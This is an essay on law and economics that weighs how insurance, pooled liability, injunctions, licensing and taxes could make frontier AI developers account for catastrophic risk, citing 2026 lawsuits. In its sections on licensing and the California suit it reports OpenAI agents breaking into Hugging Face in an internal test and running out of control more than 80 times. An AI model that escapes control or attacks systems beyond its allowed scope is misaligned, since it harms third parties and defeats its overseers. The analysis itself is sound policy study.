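According to the Greek news site Liberal.gr, the Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks, arranged with help from the broker Aon. Semafor notes that the amount is disputed. OpenAI had also considered setting aside investors' money to pay claims and discussed setting up a captive, an insurer owned by the company it covers. Google, Meta and Microsoft already use captives for some of their internet liabilities. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* reports that Anthropic was using its own funds to help pay a $1.5 billion settlement. The settlement, with authors who had sued over copyright, was five times OpenAI's reported insurance.

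In the running example, an insurer with a $300 million limit would gain $150,000 a year from halving the risk of the trillion-dollar disaster, so it would have no financial reason to make a developer spend $200 million.

A year later, the insurance market had not grown to match the companies. Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, sells cover for errors by AI models with a limit of $50 million, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. The head of Testudo, a British AI insurer, said that the biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth", though he has an interest in drawing attention to the gap. Small policies can still have some effect, because insurers often test a model before covering it, which works as an informal audit.

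Insurers worry most about many claims arriving at once. Aon's Kevin Kalinich said the industry could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss from one company, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. A fault in a widely used model could produce thousands of simultaneous claims. Ordinary insurance uses the premiums of the many customers who have no accident to pay for the few who do, and this arrangement fails when the same fault causes accidents for everyone.

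Insurers have been removing cover for AI risks from ordinary business policies. In January 2026 the organisation that drafts standard policy wording for much of the American market released its first exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The broadest removes cover for injuries and property damage caused by AI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026). By mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 such exclusions across 49 states, according to a review cited in Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. An insurer may file an exclusion without using it. AIG, one of the largest American insurers, told the Illinois regulator that it had no plans to implement its own, AI Central reports.

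Meanwhile, some companies are selling new cover. In January 2027, Cowbell, an American insurer, will start offering small and medium-sized businesses a policy that covers AI agents exceeding their authority, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*. Many of these products come with conditions. Bloomberg Law describes policies that exclude "black-box" systems the customer can't explain, which could rule out most frontier models.

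The insurance exclusions mainly affect businesses that use AI, but they may also affect developers indirectly. A hospital that isn't insured against an AI system's mistakes might buy fewer AI products, choose a more reliable model, or ask the developer to promise compensation. Any of these would make a risky model less profitable for its developer, even if nobody sued.

Anthropic's warning to investors, mentioned in the first section, comes from its share-offering registration statement (S-1), which became public on 26 October 2026. The company wrote that after a catastrophic incident "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate," might have "sufficient capacity or expertise" to cover the exposure, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. It described the market for AI-specific risks as "nascent and evolving"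 and said it could face "potentially significant uninsured losses". In the filing's summary of risks, it also wrote that "our contractual protections and insurance may be insufficient", according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

Anthropic amended the document on 2 November, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026), and again on 10 November. The warning about the whole insurance industry was apparently still in the 10 November version, because the advocacy groups that sued the company two days later cited that version as the source of the warning (Athrappully, 2026).

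Companies list every risk they can think of in such filings, because shareholders can sue over a danger the company failed to mention. The warning is therefore weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. It is better evidence about insurance, since the insurers and brokers quoted above say much the same. The warning also means that Anthropic's investors have agreed to carry a risk they know nobody else will take.

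### Making developers answer for one another

Friedman, a law student at the University of Pennsylvania, proposes shared residual liability for catastrophes. The developer that caused the catastrophe would pay first. If it could not pay everything, the other frontier developers would together owe the rest, in proportion to how risky each of them was. He models the scheme on the American state funds that make insurance companies pay the claims of an insurer that fails.

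Suppose the developer with $50 billion has four rivals with $200 billion each. If the developer causes $1 trillion in harm, it pays $50 billion and the rivals pay $800 billion, so victims recover 85% of their losses instead of 5%. The $200 million precaution is still worth only $25 million to the developer, but it is now worth $100 million to each rival and $425 million to the five companies together.

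The scheme does not directly make the risky developer more careful. It works only if rivals put pressure on the developer or help to pay for the precaution. The developer needs another $175 million before the precaution becomes worthwhile. A rival that supplied all of it would end up $75 million worse off, while two that split it would each come out ahead. Each would rather let the others pay, so they need a way to act together. Friedman expects them to sign safety agreements, share tools for keeping AI systems under control, require outside audits of one another and form mutual insurers, as many large American law firms have done.

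Rival laboratories can recognize a dangerous shortcut far better than most officials can. The scheme also gives companies a reason to give away their good safety techniques, because a competitor's accident would cost them money. Friedman hopes this would ease the race between developers, who each fear falling behind if they are careful.

Moral hazard is a worry, because a developer's rivals now pay for part of the harm it causes. Friedman's main safeguard is to make the responsible developer exhaust its own assets before anyone else pays. Its incentive to avoid harm is then no weaker than under ordinary liability, where victims would bear the losses it couldn't cover. In exceptional cases, he would consider having rivals pay before the developer's assets run out, for instance if a failing developer was close to a major safety breakthrough, perhaps with a requirement to repay them over time.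 This seems risky, because almost any developer could claim to be close to a breakthrough.

Another difficulty is the formula for dividing the bill. Friedman suggests measuring risk by computing power, model size and AI revenue, all of which reflect how much a company builds. A developer would owe less if it trained a smaller model, but its share would stay the same if it doubled its testing. The formula would therefore discourage building large models more than it would encourage care, unless inspectors could also score each developer's precautions.

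The rivals might also be worth less by the time they had to pay, because a catastrophe caused by one AI system would probably lead governments to restrict the rivals' systems and investors to sell the rivals' shares. If the four rivals lost half their assets, victims would recover $450 billion instead of $850 billion. Developers outside the reach of American courts would pay nothing, and some would gain from the damage to their competitors.

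Monitoring by rivals also has drawbacks. Rivals would need access to unreleased models and security plans, and they might call a competitor's model unsafe in order to delay it. Friedman suggests an exemption from competition law so that developers can agree on safety measures. A broad exemption could let them agree on prices as well, so an official would probably have to approve each agreement.

Finally, as Friedman acknowledges, the scheme adds nothing where the developer is not liable. If victims cannot prove negligence, there is no unpaid judgment to share.

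### The nuclear precedent

The United States requires nuclear plant operators to carry insurance and to pool their liability. Congress set up this system in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. At the time, utilities would not build reactors without a limit on their liability, and insurers would cover only a small part of the damage from a serious accident. In 2024 Congress extended the law to 2065.

| Layer | Who pays | Current amount |
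|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | The insurers of the site where the accident happened | $500 million |
| Payments after the accident | The operators of all large reactors | About $158 million per reactor, at most about $25 million of it in any year |
| Further compensation | Congress decides | No fixed amount |

With about 95 reactors, the second layer comes to roughly $15 billion. A 5% surcharge can bring the total from both layers to a little over $16 billion. The Three Mile Island accident in 1979 led to about $71 million in claims and legal costs, which the first layer covered in full. Operators have never had to pay into the second layer.

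Price-Anderson protects the responsible company more than Friedman's scheme would. If an accident caused $10 billion in damage, insurers would pay $500 million and every operator, including the one responsible, would owe $100 million for each of its reactors. The responsible operator's other assets would be safe. It would still lose its plant and perhaps its licence, which gives it a strong reason, separate from liability, to be careful.

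The limit on liability also works as a subsidy. Japan's government has estimated the cost of the Fukushima disaster at more than ¥20 trillion, well over $100 billion. If an American accident cost $150 billion, the two layers would cover about a tenth of it. The limit makes nuclear power cheaper than if operators had to cover the whole risk, as Congress intended when it was trying to start the industry. A similar limit for frontier AI would encourage companies to build more.

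Some insurance executives and other industry officials have called for the federal government to backstop AI liabilities, Hindustan Times reports. If the government agreed to cover all liabilities above $10 billion for free, the $200 million precaution in the running example would be worth $5 million to the developer, down from $25 million. The government could avoid this drop by charging each developer a premium based on its precautions, but officials would have to estimate the risk that private insurers say they can't price.

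Nuclear operators monitor one another. A few months after Three Mile Island, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members' plants and compares their performance. Shared liability may have helped, since an accident at one plant could cost every operator money. But operators also feared that a second accident would turn the public against the whole industry, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses and inspects every reactor. It is hard to tell how much of the monitoring would have happened without that fear and the Commission's oversight.

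The scheme is also easier to run for reactors than for AI. A reactor is expensive, stays in one place and needs a licence, so officials know who owes what. AI developers can train models in several countries or publish the weights for anyone to use. The amounts would also have to be far larger for AI. The nuclear fund equals about an eighth of the cash and short-term investments that Anthropic held in June 2026.

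### Disasters that leave nobody to sue

All these arrangements depend on someone collecting money after the disaster. Human extinction would leave nobody to collect it, and a collapse of government could leave no court to award it.

An insurer would not charge for the risk of human extinction, because it would never have to pay the claim. Suppose a tenth of the 0.1% yearly risk in the example were a risk of extinction. However much capital the insurer had, its premium would reflect only the other nine tenths, so a precaution that reduced only the risk of extinction would not lower the developer's premium. Shared liability has the same limit, because the developer's rivals would not expect to be alive to pay their share.

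Insurance or pooled liability could still reduce the risk of extinction indirectly if the precautions that prevent survivable accidents also prevent unsurvivable ones, as better containment might. But a developer would have no financial reason to buy extra containment needed only for the worst case, and insurers would have no reason to ask for it. To affect that decision, the law has to impose a cost or a restriction while the developer and the courts still exist. Punitive damages for near misses would do this, and requiring developers to post collateral before they release a model might too.

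## Orders that stop, delay or exclude a model

A court or regulator can forbid a developer to train, sell or keep a model. Such an order can take effect before any harm happens, and can easily cost the developer more than the largest fine the law allows. A developer that faces only fines or damages can still choose to go ahead and pay them.

### What a delay costs

A model that earns a third of Anthropic's revenue, using the earlier figure of $32.6 billion a year, brings in about $10.9 billion a year, or $30 million a day. A three-month delay would cost about $2.7 billion in sales. The table compares this loss with the EU's maximum fine and shows how likely each would have to be to deter a violation worth $500 million to the developer.

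| Consequence | Cost | *q* needed to deter a $500 million gain |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum EU fine | $0.98 billion | 0.51 |
| One-month delay | $0.9 billion | 0.55 |
| Three-month delay | $2.7 billion | 0.18 |
| One-year delay | $10.9 billion | 0.05 |

The EU's maximum fine equals about 33 days of delay, and California's $1 million fine about 48 minutes.

Lost sales only roughly measure what a delay costs a company. Some customers would keep paying for the older model, and the company would save the cost of running the new one. If half the revenue continued, the three-month delay would cost $1.4 billion. But customers who leave for a rival may not come back. If the company permanently lost 5% of its revenue this way, that would cost another $4.9 billion over three years.

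In aviation, American regulators grounded Boeing's 737 MAX for 20 months after two crashes killed 346 people. In January 2020 Boeing estimated the cost of the grounding at more than $18 billion. Its criminal fine, a year later, was $243.6 million.

A delay also causes a loss to society that a fine doesn't, because nobody receives the revenue from the sales it prevents, and customers go without the model. Suppose a three-month delay costs $2.7 billion and the disaster it might prevent would do $1 trillion in harm. The delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the probability of the disaster by at least 0.27 percentage points, or by more if customers' losses count. Halting a model might therefore make sense if its developer can't contain it, but would make little sense over a late report.

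### Approval before release

Under a licensing system, a company needs official approval before it acts, as drug makers do to sell a medicine and utilities do to run a reactor. No American law requires a licence to train or release a frontier model. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill comes fairly close, because it would bar developers from releasing advanced systems unless they took part in a federal testing programme. China requires companies to pass a security assessment and register before they offer many generative AI services to the public.

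Licensing shifts the burden of proof to the developer. In a lawsuit, the plaintiff has to show that a model is dangerous, and the company can usually keep selling it during the case. Under licensing, the developer can't earn anything from the model until it shows that the model is safe enough. This shift matters a great deal when nobody knows how dangerous a model is, because whoever has the burden of proof will often fail to meet it.

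A licence can also make a developer more careful. Suppose failing a safety review delays a model by three months and costs the developer $2.7 billion, and extra precautions would raise the chance of passing from 60% to 90%. The developer would spend up to about $0.8 billion on those precautions. But it might equally spend the money on learning how to pass the review without making the model safer, so the strength of the incentive depends on how well the tests measure safety.

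The timing of approval determines whether a licence affects how much a company does as well as how carefully it does it. A licence to release a model doesn't cover training or internal use, such as the internal test in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A licence to start a large training run would have applied earlier, but officials would then have to judge a model that doesn't exist yet. Licensing bodies also tend to be slow, because the public blames them for approving something that kills people but rarely notices the useful products they delay.

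### Keeping a model out of a market

Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can ask a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it. The Commission can also ask for safety measures if its own evaluation of the model raises serious and substantiated concerns about a systemic risk. Before making a request, it can discuss the problem with the provider and accept binding commitments instead. As of early December 2026, the Commission doesn't seem to have used these powers to exclude any frontier model.

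A provider that ignores such a request faces the usual maximum fine of 3% of turnover, which may be too little to make it comply. Suppose the model that earns $10.9 billion a year makes a fifth of that in the EU. Withdrawing it there would cost the company $2.2 billion a year, more than twice the maximum fine. Article 101 includes no daily fines, so a company that compared only the fine and the lost revenue might pay once and keep selling. But the Commission could presumably open a second case, and few European banks or hospitals would want to depend on a model that the EU had told its provider to withdraw.

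A developer excluded from one market can still build the model, sell it elsewhere and use it internally. Exclusion lowers *R* in the expression for the developer's payoff but does not change *p*. A company that mainly wants to reach a research breakthrough first would lose very little.

Governments can also stop a company from selling abroad. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. In May, two days before companies had to comply, it announced that it was withdrawing the rule. The department later restricted exports of two Anthropic models, and lifted them in June 2026. If half the revenue of the $10.9 billion model came from other countries, each month of such a restriction would cost about $0.45 billion.

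Officials can impose export controls quickly and without proving in court that the company did anything wrong. That makes the threat credible, but it also weakens the link between the penalty and the company's behaviour. A restriction deters carelessness only if a more careful developer could have avoided it. Restricting every model above a certain capability mainly discourages developers from building more capable models. If officials instead restrict companies they dislike, developers learn to be friendlier to the government.

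### Giving up profits and deleting models

Disgorgement is an order to hand over the gains from unlawful conduct. By itself it can't deter a company that might get away with the violation. If skipping a safeguard is worth $500 million and the chance of punishment is 50%, the company expects to keep $250 million, and at worst it ends up where it started. To deter it, a court would have to add a penalty of more than

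**g(1 − q)/q = $500 million × 0.5/0.5 = $500 million**

With the $500 million the company gives up, the total comes to $1 billion, the same as under Becker's condition. If *q* were 20%, the added penalty would have to exceed $2 billion.

A frontier developer's gain is hard to calculate. OpenAI spends far more than it earns, so it could argue that it has no profits to give up. A developer that rushes a test may gain a few weeks' lead over a rival, and that lead would not appear in its accounts. A court could instead count the money the developer saved by not building a secure test environment, but that amount might be small.

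American law also limits who can get disgorgement. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the provision the FTC had long used to recover money in federal court allows only injunctions. Since 2024, California has let its Attorney General seek disgorgement in unfair competition cases, but private plaintiffs under the same law can generally recover only money or property the company took from them.

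An order to delete a model takes away something more valuable than past profits. The FTC has obtained several:

- In 2019 it ordered Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, to delete the data it had harvested from Facebook users and any algorithms derived from it.
- In 2021 Everalbum, a photo app, agreed to delete facial recognition models that it had trained on customers' pictures.
- In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy models built with data from children under 13 and to pay $1.5 million.
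- In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to delete photographs and the models made from them, and to stop using facial recognition for security for five years.

Suppose a frontier developer saved $500 million by training on data it had no right to use, and replacing the model would cost $5 billion. A 10% chance of having to delete the model would cancel the gain. But these precedents involve small models or specialised tools. All except the Cambridge Analytica order came from settlements, so no judge has decided whether the FTC could make an unwilling company destroy a model worth billions. In its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, Anthropic agreed to destroy its pirated copies of books but kept its models.

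Deletion is also a better remedy for improperly obtained training data than for a containment failure. Deleting a model trained on stolen photographs removes the company's benefit from the theft. If a model escaped during a test, deletion would stop that model, but the staff would still know how to train another. Whoever issues the order would also have to specify whether it covers successor models trained partly on the deleted model's output.

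### What a judge has to find

An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. A company that disobeys is in contempt of court, and the judge can fine it more each day until it complies. If the order names an executive, the judge can jail that person.

After a trial, a judge can grant an injunction if the plaintiff has proved a violation that is likely to continue or recur. Developers have more to fear from a temporary injunction, which can stop them while the case is still being decided. American judges usually ask whether the plaintiff is likely to win, whether the plaintiff would meanwhile suffer harm that money can't repair, which side the decision would hurt more, and whether an injunction would serve the public interest.

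Judge Richard Posner turned these questions into a formula in *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products* (1986), and compared it to Learned Hand's test for negligence. If *w* is the plaintiff's chance of winning at trial, the judge should grant the injunction when

**w × harm the order would prevent > (1 − w) × harm the order would do**

Suppose a three-month halt would cost the developer $2.7 billion and the plaintiff has a 30% chance of winning. To justify the halt under the formula, it would have to prevent more than $6.3 billion in expected harm, which for a $1 trillion disaster means lowering the probability by more than 0.63 percentage points. If the plaintiff's chance of winning were 60%, the threshold would be 0.18 points. Most judges don't use the formula, but it explains why a plaintiff with a weak case can win a halt only if the danger is very large.

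Governments often have an easier test to meet. In *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), California's Supreme Court held that if a public body will probably prove a breach of a law that provides for injunctions, judges should presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. If the defendant shows that it would suffer grave or irreparable harm, the presumption gives way and the judge compares the two harms. A developer facing billions in lost sales could probably show such harm.

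### Public nuisance

Three of the four sets of lawsuits filed in 2026 claim a public nuisance directly, and the fourth relies on the idea. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that everyone shares. Governments traditionally used the claim against people who blocked highways or polluted rivers. The claim suits dangers that affect many people a little, because the state doesn't have to identify each victim. The court can order the defendant to end the nuisance or pay to clean it up.

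California's courts require a public nuisance to be a substantial and unreasonable interference, so they weigh the harm against the social value of the activity. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state argues that the danger to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the value of unsafe testing. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) uses a much looser definition of public nuisance, "any annoyance to the community or harm to public health".

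Judges disagree about whether nuisance claims should apply to companies that make lawful products. Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson in 2021 because it thought the trial judge had extended nuisance law too far. A California appeals court upheld nuisance liability in 2017 against companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes.

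A recent case against Meta is closer to AI. In August 2026 New Mexico won a $567 million order to abate a public nuisance, on top of a $375 million jury penalty, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*. The penalty was the $5,000 maximum for each of the 75,000 violations the jury found. But the case concerned a product already in use, and a judge would have to go considerably further to stop a company from developing a new one.

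### The lawsuits of 2026

| Suit | Legal ground | Limits sought on development | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida against OpenAI and Sam Altman, 1 June | Deceptive trade practices, negligence, product liability, misrepresentation, public nuisance | No new models without independent safeguards and approval (motion of 28 September) | No ruling on the motion reported |
| Eight states against OpenAI, 14 October | Consumer protection, public nuisance | No self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure they are aligned with human values | Pending |
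| Public Citizen coalition against five developers, 12 November | California's Unfair Competition Law | Nothing more capable than each company's best current model | Pending |
| California against OpenAI, 16 November | Unfair Competition Law, public nuisance | Monitoring systems and secure test environments | Pending |

All the plaintiffs' claims about the companies' conduct are still allegations. No court is known to have decided whether any defendant broke the law.

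Florida sued first, after prosecutors reviewed the ChatGPT logs of the man accused of a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The state alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while concealing serious risks. OpenAI says ChatGPT is "not responsible for this terrible crime", according to Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*. In its June complaint, the state sought damages, penalties of up to $10,000 per wilful violation, and orders barring misleading marketing and the collection of young children's data without parental consent. It didn't ask the court to halt the development of new models.

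OpenAI moved the case to federal court on 2 July, arguing that one claim depended on a federal children's privacy law. A federal judge returned it to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). The dispute over which court should hear the case took about ten weeks, nearly as long as the delay in the example above.

Florida then asked the state court for a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI from developing any new model without independent safeguards and approval, and from offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). Florida's Attorney General, James Uthmeier, wrote that OpenAI's leaders "have asked the government to tie them to the mast", and the motion uses their statements as evidence. Altman had told the UN Security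 Council that OpenAI "should not train models" without "an extremely strong case" that people can keep them under control, Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* reports. Paul Christiano, a new member of OpenAI's board, had said he saw a meaningful risk of a catastrophic loss of control in the very near term.

Florida argues that it needs to show only a clear legal right to the order, which it can do by showing that it is likely to win. Even if the judge agrees, the request has two weak points. First, the complaint is mostly about harm to ChatGPT's users and misleading statements to them, and stopping all new models is a strange remedy for misleading statements. Second, the statute that Florida cites makes injunctions effective throughout the state, and Tom's Hardware doubts that an order would apply outside it. Courts can sometimes order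 a defendant to change what it does elsewhere, but OpenAI is based in San Francisco, and a Florida judge may hesitate to control research in California.

OpenAI replied that it had already paused training of its most capable models and would resume only when confident in additional safeguards. The pause makes an order look less urgent, but an order would still matter because OpenAI can end the pause whenever it likes, while the order Florida seeks would require someone else to agree before training could resume. The motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

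Eight states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) have each sued OpenAI in their own courts, alleging that it presented ChatGPT as safe while the chatbot reinforced delusions and coached some users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. The states want penalties, damages and changes to how ChatGPT works, according to Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026). Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports that they also want the profits OpenAI made from young users who came to harm. Some want OpenAI to delete minors' data. OpenAI answered that no system is perfect and that it had introduced protections for younger users, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026).

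The demand about self-improving models could be the most burdensome part of these suits, since frontier developers increasingly use their models to help build the next ones. It is also the hardest to turn into an order, because an injunction has to be clear enough for the defendant to know what it forbids, and there is no accepted test of whether a model is aligned with human values. Eight judges could each adopt a different test, and OpenAI would have to satisfy the strictest, at least if the orders applied to its work outside those states.

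**The Public Citizen coalition** seeks the broadest restrictions. Its four non-profit members (Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI) sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that they want an immediate ban on each company developing or deploying anything more capable than its current best model. They argue that the companies violate California's public policies on safe AI development, public nuisance and unauthorised access to computers. They also cite a state law that bars developers from arguing in their defence that their AI caused the harm autonomously.

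Private groups can use the Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property. The plaintiffs say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with threats from advancing models, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. That could be enough, because in 2023 California's Supreme Court let a doctors' association sue the insurer Aetna on the grounds that it had spent staff time responding to a policy that threatened its mission.

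California judges normally require private plaintiffs, but not public bodies, to post a bond when they win a temporary injunction. The bond covers the defendant's losses if the order turns out to be wrong. A bond covering even a tenth of the $2.7 billion loss in the example would be $270 million, and the coalition has sued five developers. A judge could set a far smaller bond, but the companies would then have little protection against a mistaken order.

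The freeze would hold each of the five companies at its current level, so whichever had the best model would keep its lead for as long as the order lasted. The company in last place would have the most reason to fight the order. The judge would also need a way to decide whether a new model was more capable than an old one, which is difficult when the new model is better at some tasks and worse at others.

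California's own suit is about how OpenAI tests its models. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the company misled the public about its safeguards and that the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The complaint says OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK notes that these aren't 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the suit would force the company to adopt monitoring systems and secure test environments.

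California also seeks disgorgement and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 violations and penalized both named OpenAI entities for each one, the total would be $400,000. If it counted every misleading statement that reached a customer, the total could be far larger. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld a penalty of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson that was based on a count of individual deceptive communications about a medical implant.

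According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri objected that the suit seems to target OpenAI alone for a problem that all the major laboratories have found. He said the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand and address the problem. If other laboratories have had similar failures, that may be a reason to sue them too, but it doesn't show that OpenAI took proper care.

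California's request seems the most likely of the four to succeed. It concerns events that have already happened, the remedy matches the alleged wrong, and a judge can check whether a company has installed monitoring. It would also slow development less than the other three would. The state's large stake in the industry may be one reason Bonta asked for safer testing instead of a freeze. The Los Angeles Times reports that the industry attracted $366 billion of venture capital to California in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic.

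### Should a judge decide this?

Judges are not experts on training runs, and an order to develop models safely could require them to supervise a company for years. OpenAI made a broader version of this objection in an earlier case in Hawaii, where a resident sued to keep its products out of the state until it had adequate safeguards. According to the plaintiff's essay in Today Headline, *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, the company argued that regulating AI is a "political question" for Congress and the president.

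The Supreme Court took a similar view in *American Electric Power v. Connecticut* (2011), in which several states had asked a federal court to limit power companies' greenhouse gas emissions as a public nuisance. The Court refused because Congress had already given that decision to the Environmental Protection Agency, which has scientific staff that judges lack. The precedent is of limited help to AI developers because Congress has given no agency comparable authority over frontier models, and the 2026 suits rest on state law. A judge without technical expertise can also appoint an independent expert to monitor compliance, or order a company to satisfy an outside evaluator, roughly as Florida proposes.

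The harm that worries the Public Citizen coalition most hasn't happened. Courts can act before harm occurs, but they want evidence that serious harm is highly probable. In 1981 the Illinois Supreme Court upheld an order to close a chemical-waste landfill in Wilsonville and remove the waste, although the underground collapse and explosion that experts feared had not occurred. Those experts could study the soil and the chemicals, but no comparable method exists for estimating the chance that a future model permanently escapes control.

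The plaintiffs rely instead on what the executives have said. Boston 25 News reports that Dario Amodei put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four. A court would probably admit such statements as evidence, and a company would find it awkward to call its own chief executive's warning unfounded. But Amodei was talking about the whole future of AI. To justify a freeze, a judge would need to know how much of that risk comes from the defendants' next models and how much a freeze would remove, given that developers elsewhere could continue. Using these statements in court also creates a bad incentive. If a candid estimate can help a plaintiff stop a company's business, the company's lawyers will tell executives not to give one.

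OpenAI's leaders have also argued that holding models back can be more dangerous than releasing them. Altman and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the future is safer if many people have access to AI and can build defences against its misuse, the Los Angeles Times reports. They compared this to making cars safer with seat belts and better roads instead of stopping people from driving. The argument has some force for models that defenders can use to find and repair weaknesses, but much less for an internal test, which exposes the public to risk without giving it access to the model.

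Legislators have the best claim to decide how fast a whole industry should move, because they can hear from everyone affected and write one rule for all developers. Pusateri told Florida that OpenAI wants policies that "apply to the entire AI industry – not just one company". A halt that applied only to OpenAI would send many of its customers to competitors whose models may be no safer. But Congress has passed no such rule, and the states don't want to wait. Kansas Attorney General Kris Kobach said, "We are not going to hold our breath," according to The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*. If a judge finds that a company has broken an existing law, the judge can't refuse to apply it merely because a better law might come later. The judge can, however, choose a narrower remedy than a freeze.

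The suits may affect developers even if no judge stops a model. In the example, a 5% chance of a three-month delay has an expected cost of about $136 million, many times the state fines for a single violation. But investors don't seem to think a long freeze is likely. A week after the coalition asked a court to stop Anthropic from developing anything better than it already had, they valued the company at about $2 trillion.

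## Taxes and limits on profit

Fines, damages and court orders require someone to show that a developer broke a rule or endangered others, but a legislature can tax any developer's profits or make its computing more expensive even if the developer has done neither. Most current proposals aim to raise money or help people who lose their jobs to AI, and some would not change what developers build.

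### Why a tax on profit may change nothing

Take a project with an expected reward (*pR*) of $100 billion and a cost (*C*) of $70 billion. It is worth $30 billion before tax. If the government taxes profit at rate *t*, the developer keeps

**(1 − t)(pR − C)**

which is above zero whenever *pR − C* is. At 40% the project is worth $18 billion, and the developer still builds it. The tax doesn't change how the developer ranks its options either. If a more careful version of the project were worth $25 billion before tax, the two versions would be worth $18 billion and $15 billion afterwards, and the careless one would still win.

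This holds only if the developer can deduct all its costs. If the tax applies to the whole reward, the payoff is (1 − *t*)*pR − C*, or 60 − 70, so the project would lose $10 billion and the developer abandons it. Without deductions, any tax rate above 30% would stop the project.

Actual taxes usually fall somewhere between these cases. The developer may have to spread its deductions over several years, which makes them worth less, or the project may fail and leave no income to deduct the costs from. The table assumes a 50% chance of earning $200 billion and, in the second row, five equal yearly deductions starting now, with later ones discounted by 10% a year.

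| How a 40% tax treats the $70 billion cost | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Immediate deduction, with a refund if the project fails | $18 billion |
| Deduction spread over five years, with the same refund | $13.4 billion |
| Immediate deduction, no refund if the project fails | $4 billion |
| No deduction | −$10 billion |

The third row matters most for companies whose only business is AI. Google can deduct the loss on a failed model from its advertising profits, while a specialised developer has to carry the loss forward and can use it only if it earns a profit later. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they aren't profitable.

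American tax law on equipment is currently close to the first row. A 2025 law permanently lets companies deduct the full cost of equipment in the year they buy it (Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel, *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI*, 2026). A company that also borrows to buy the equipment and deducts the interest can end up with a subsidy. Several senators want to end immediate deduction for data centres. Senator Warner's version would raise an estimated $29.9 billion over ten years (Akin, *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think*, 2026). That is about $3 billion a year from the whole industry, a fifteenth of the cash that OpenAI alone expected to use up in 2026.

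However, a profit tax can make fines a stronger deterrent. American companies generally can't deduct fines they pay to the government, so the tax reduces the gain from a violation without reducing the penalty. At the federal rate of 21%, skipping a $500 million safeguard saves a developer $395 million after tax. If regulators punish half of violations, the fine needed to deter this violation falls from $1 billion to $790 million. The tax doesn't have this effect on a developer that pays none.

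### Taxing the expected harm

The economist Arthur Pigou argued in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920) that governments should charge for the harm an activity does to other people. A Pigouvian tax on a model would equal its expected harm, *hH* in the earlier notation, whether or not the model was profitable.

If the project above carried $20 billion of expected harm, this tax would reduce its value to $10 billion and the developer would still go ahead. If it carried $40 billion, the project would lose $10 billion, so the developer would stop. Under the 40% profit tax, the developer would go ahead in both cases. A Pigouvian tax also gives the developer a reason to reduce risk, provided the tax falls when the risk falls. A $10 billion precaution that cut the expected harm from $40 billion to $15 billion would leave the developer with $5 billion, so it would take the precaution and build the model.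 Because the developer pays before anything goes wrong, the tax can also include the expected harm from disasters that would bankrupt the company or leave nobody to sue it.

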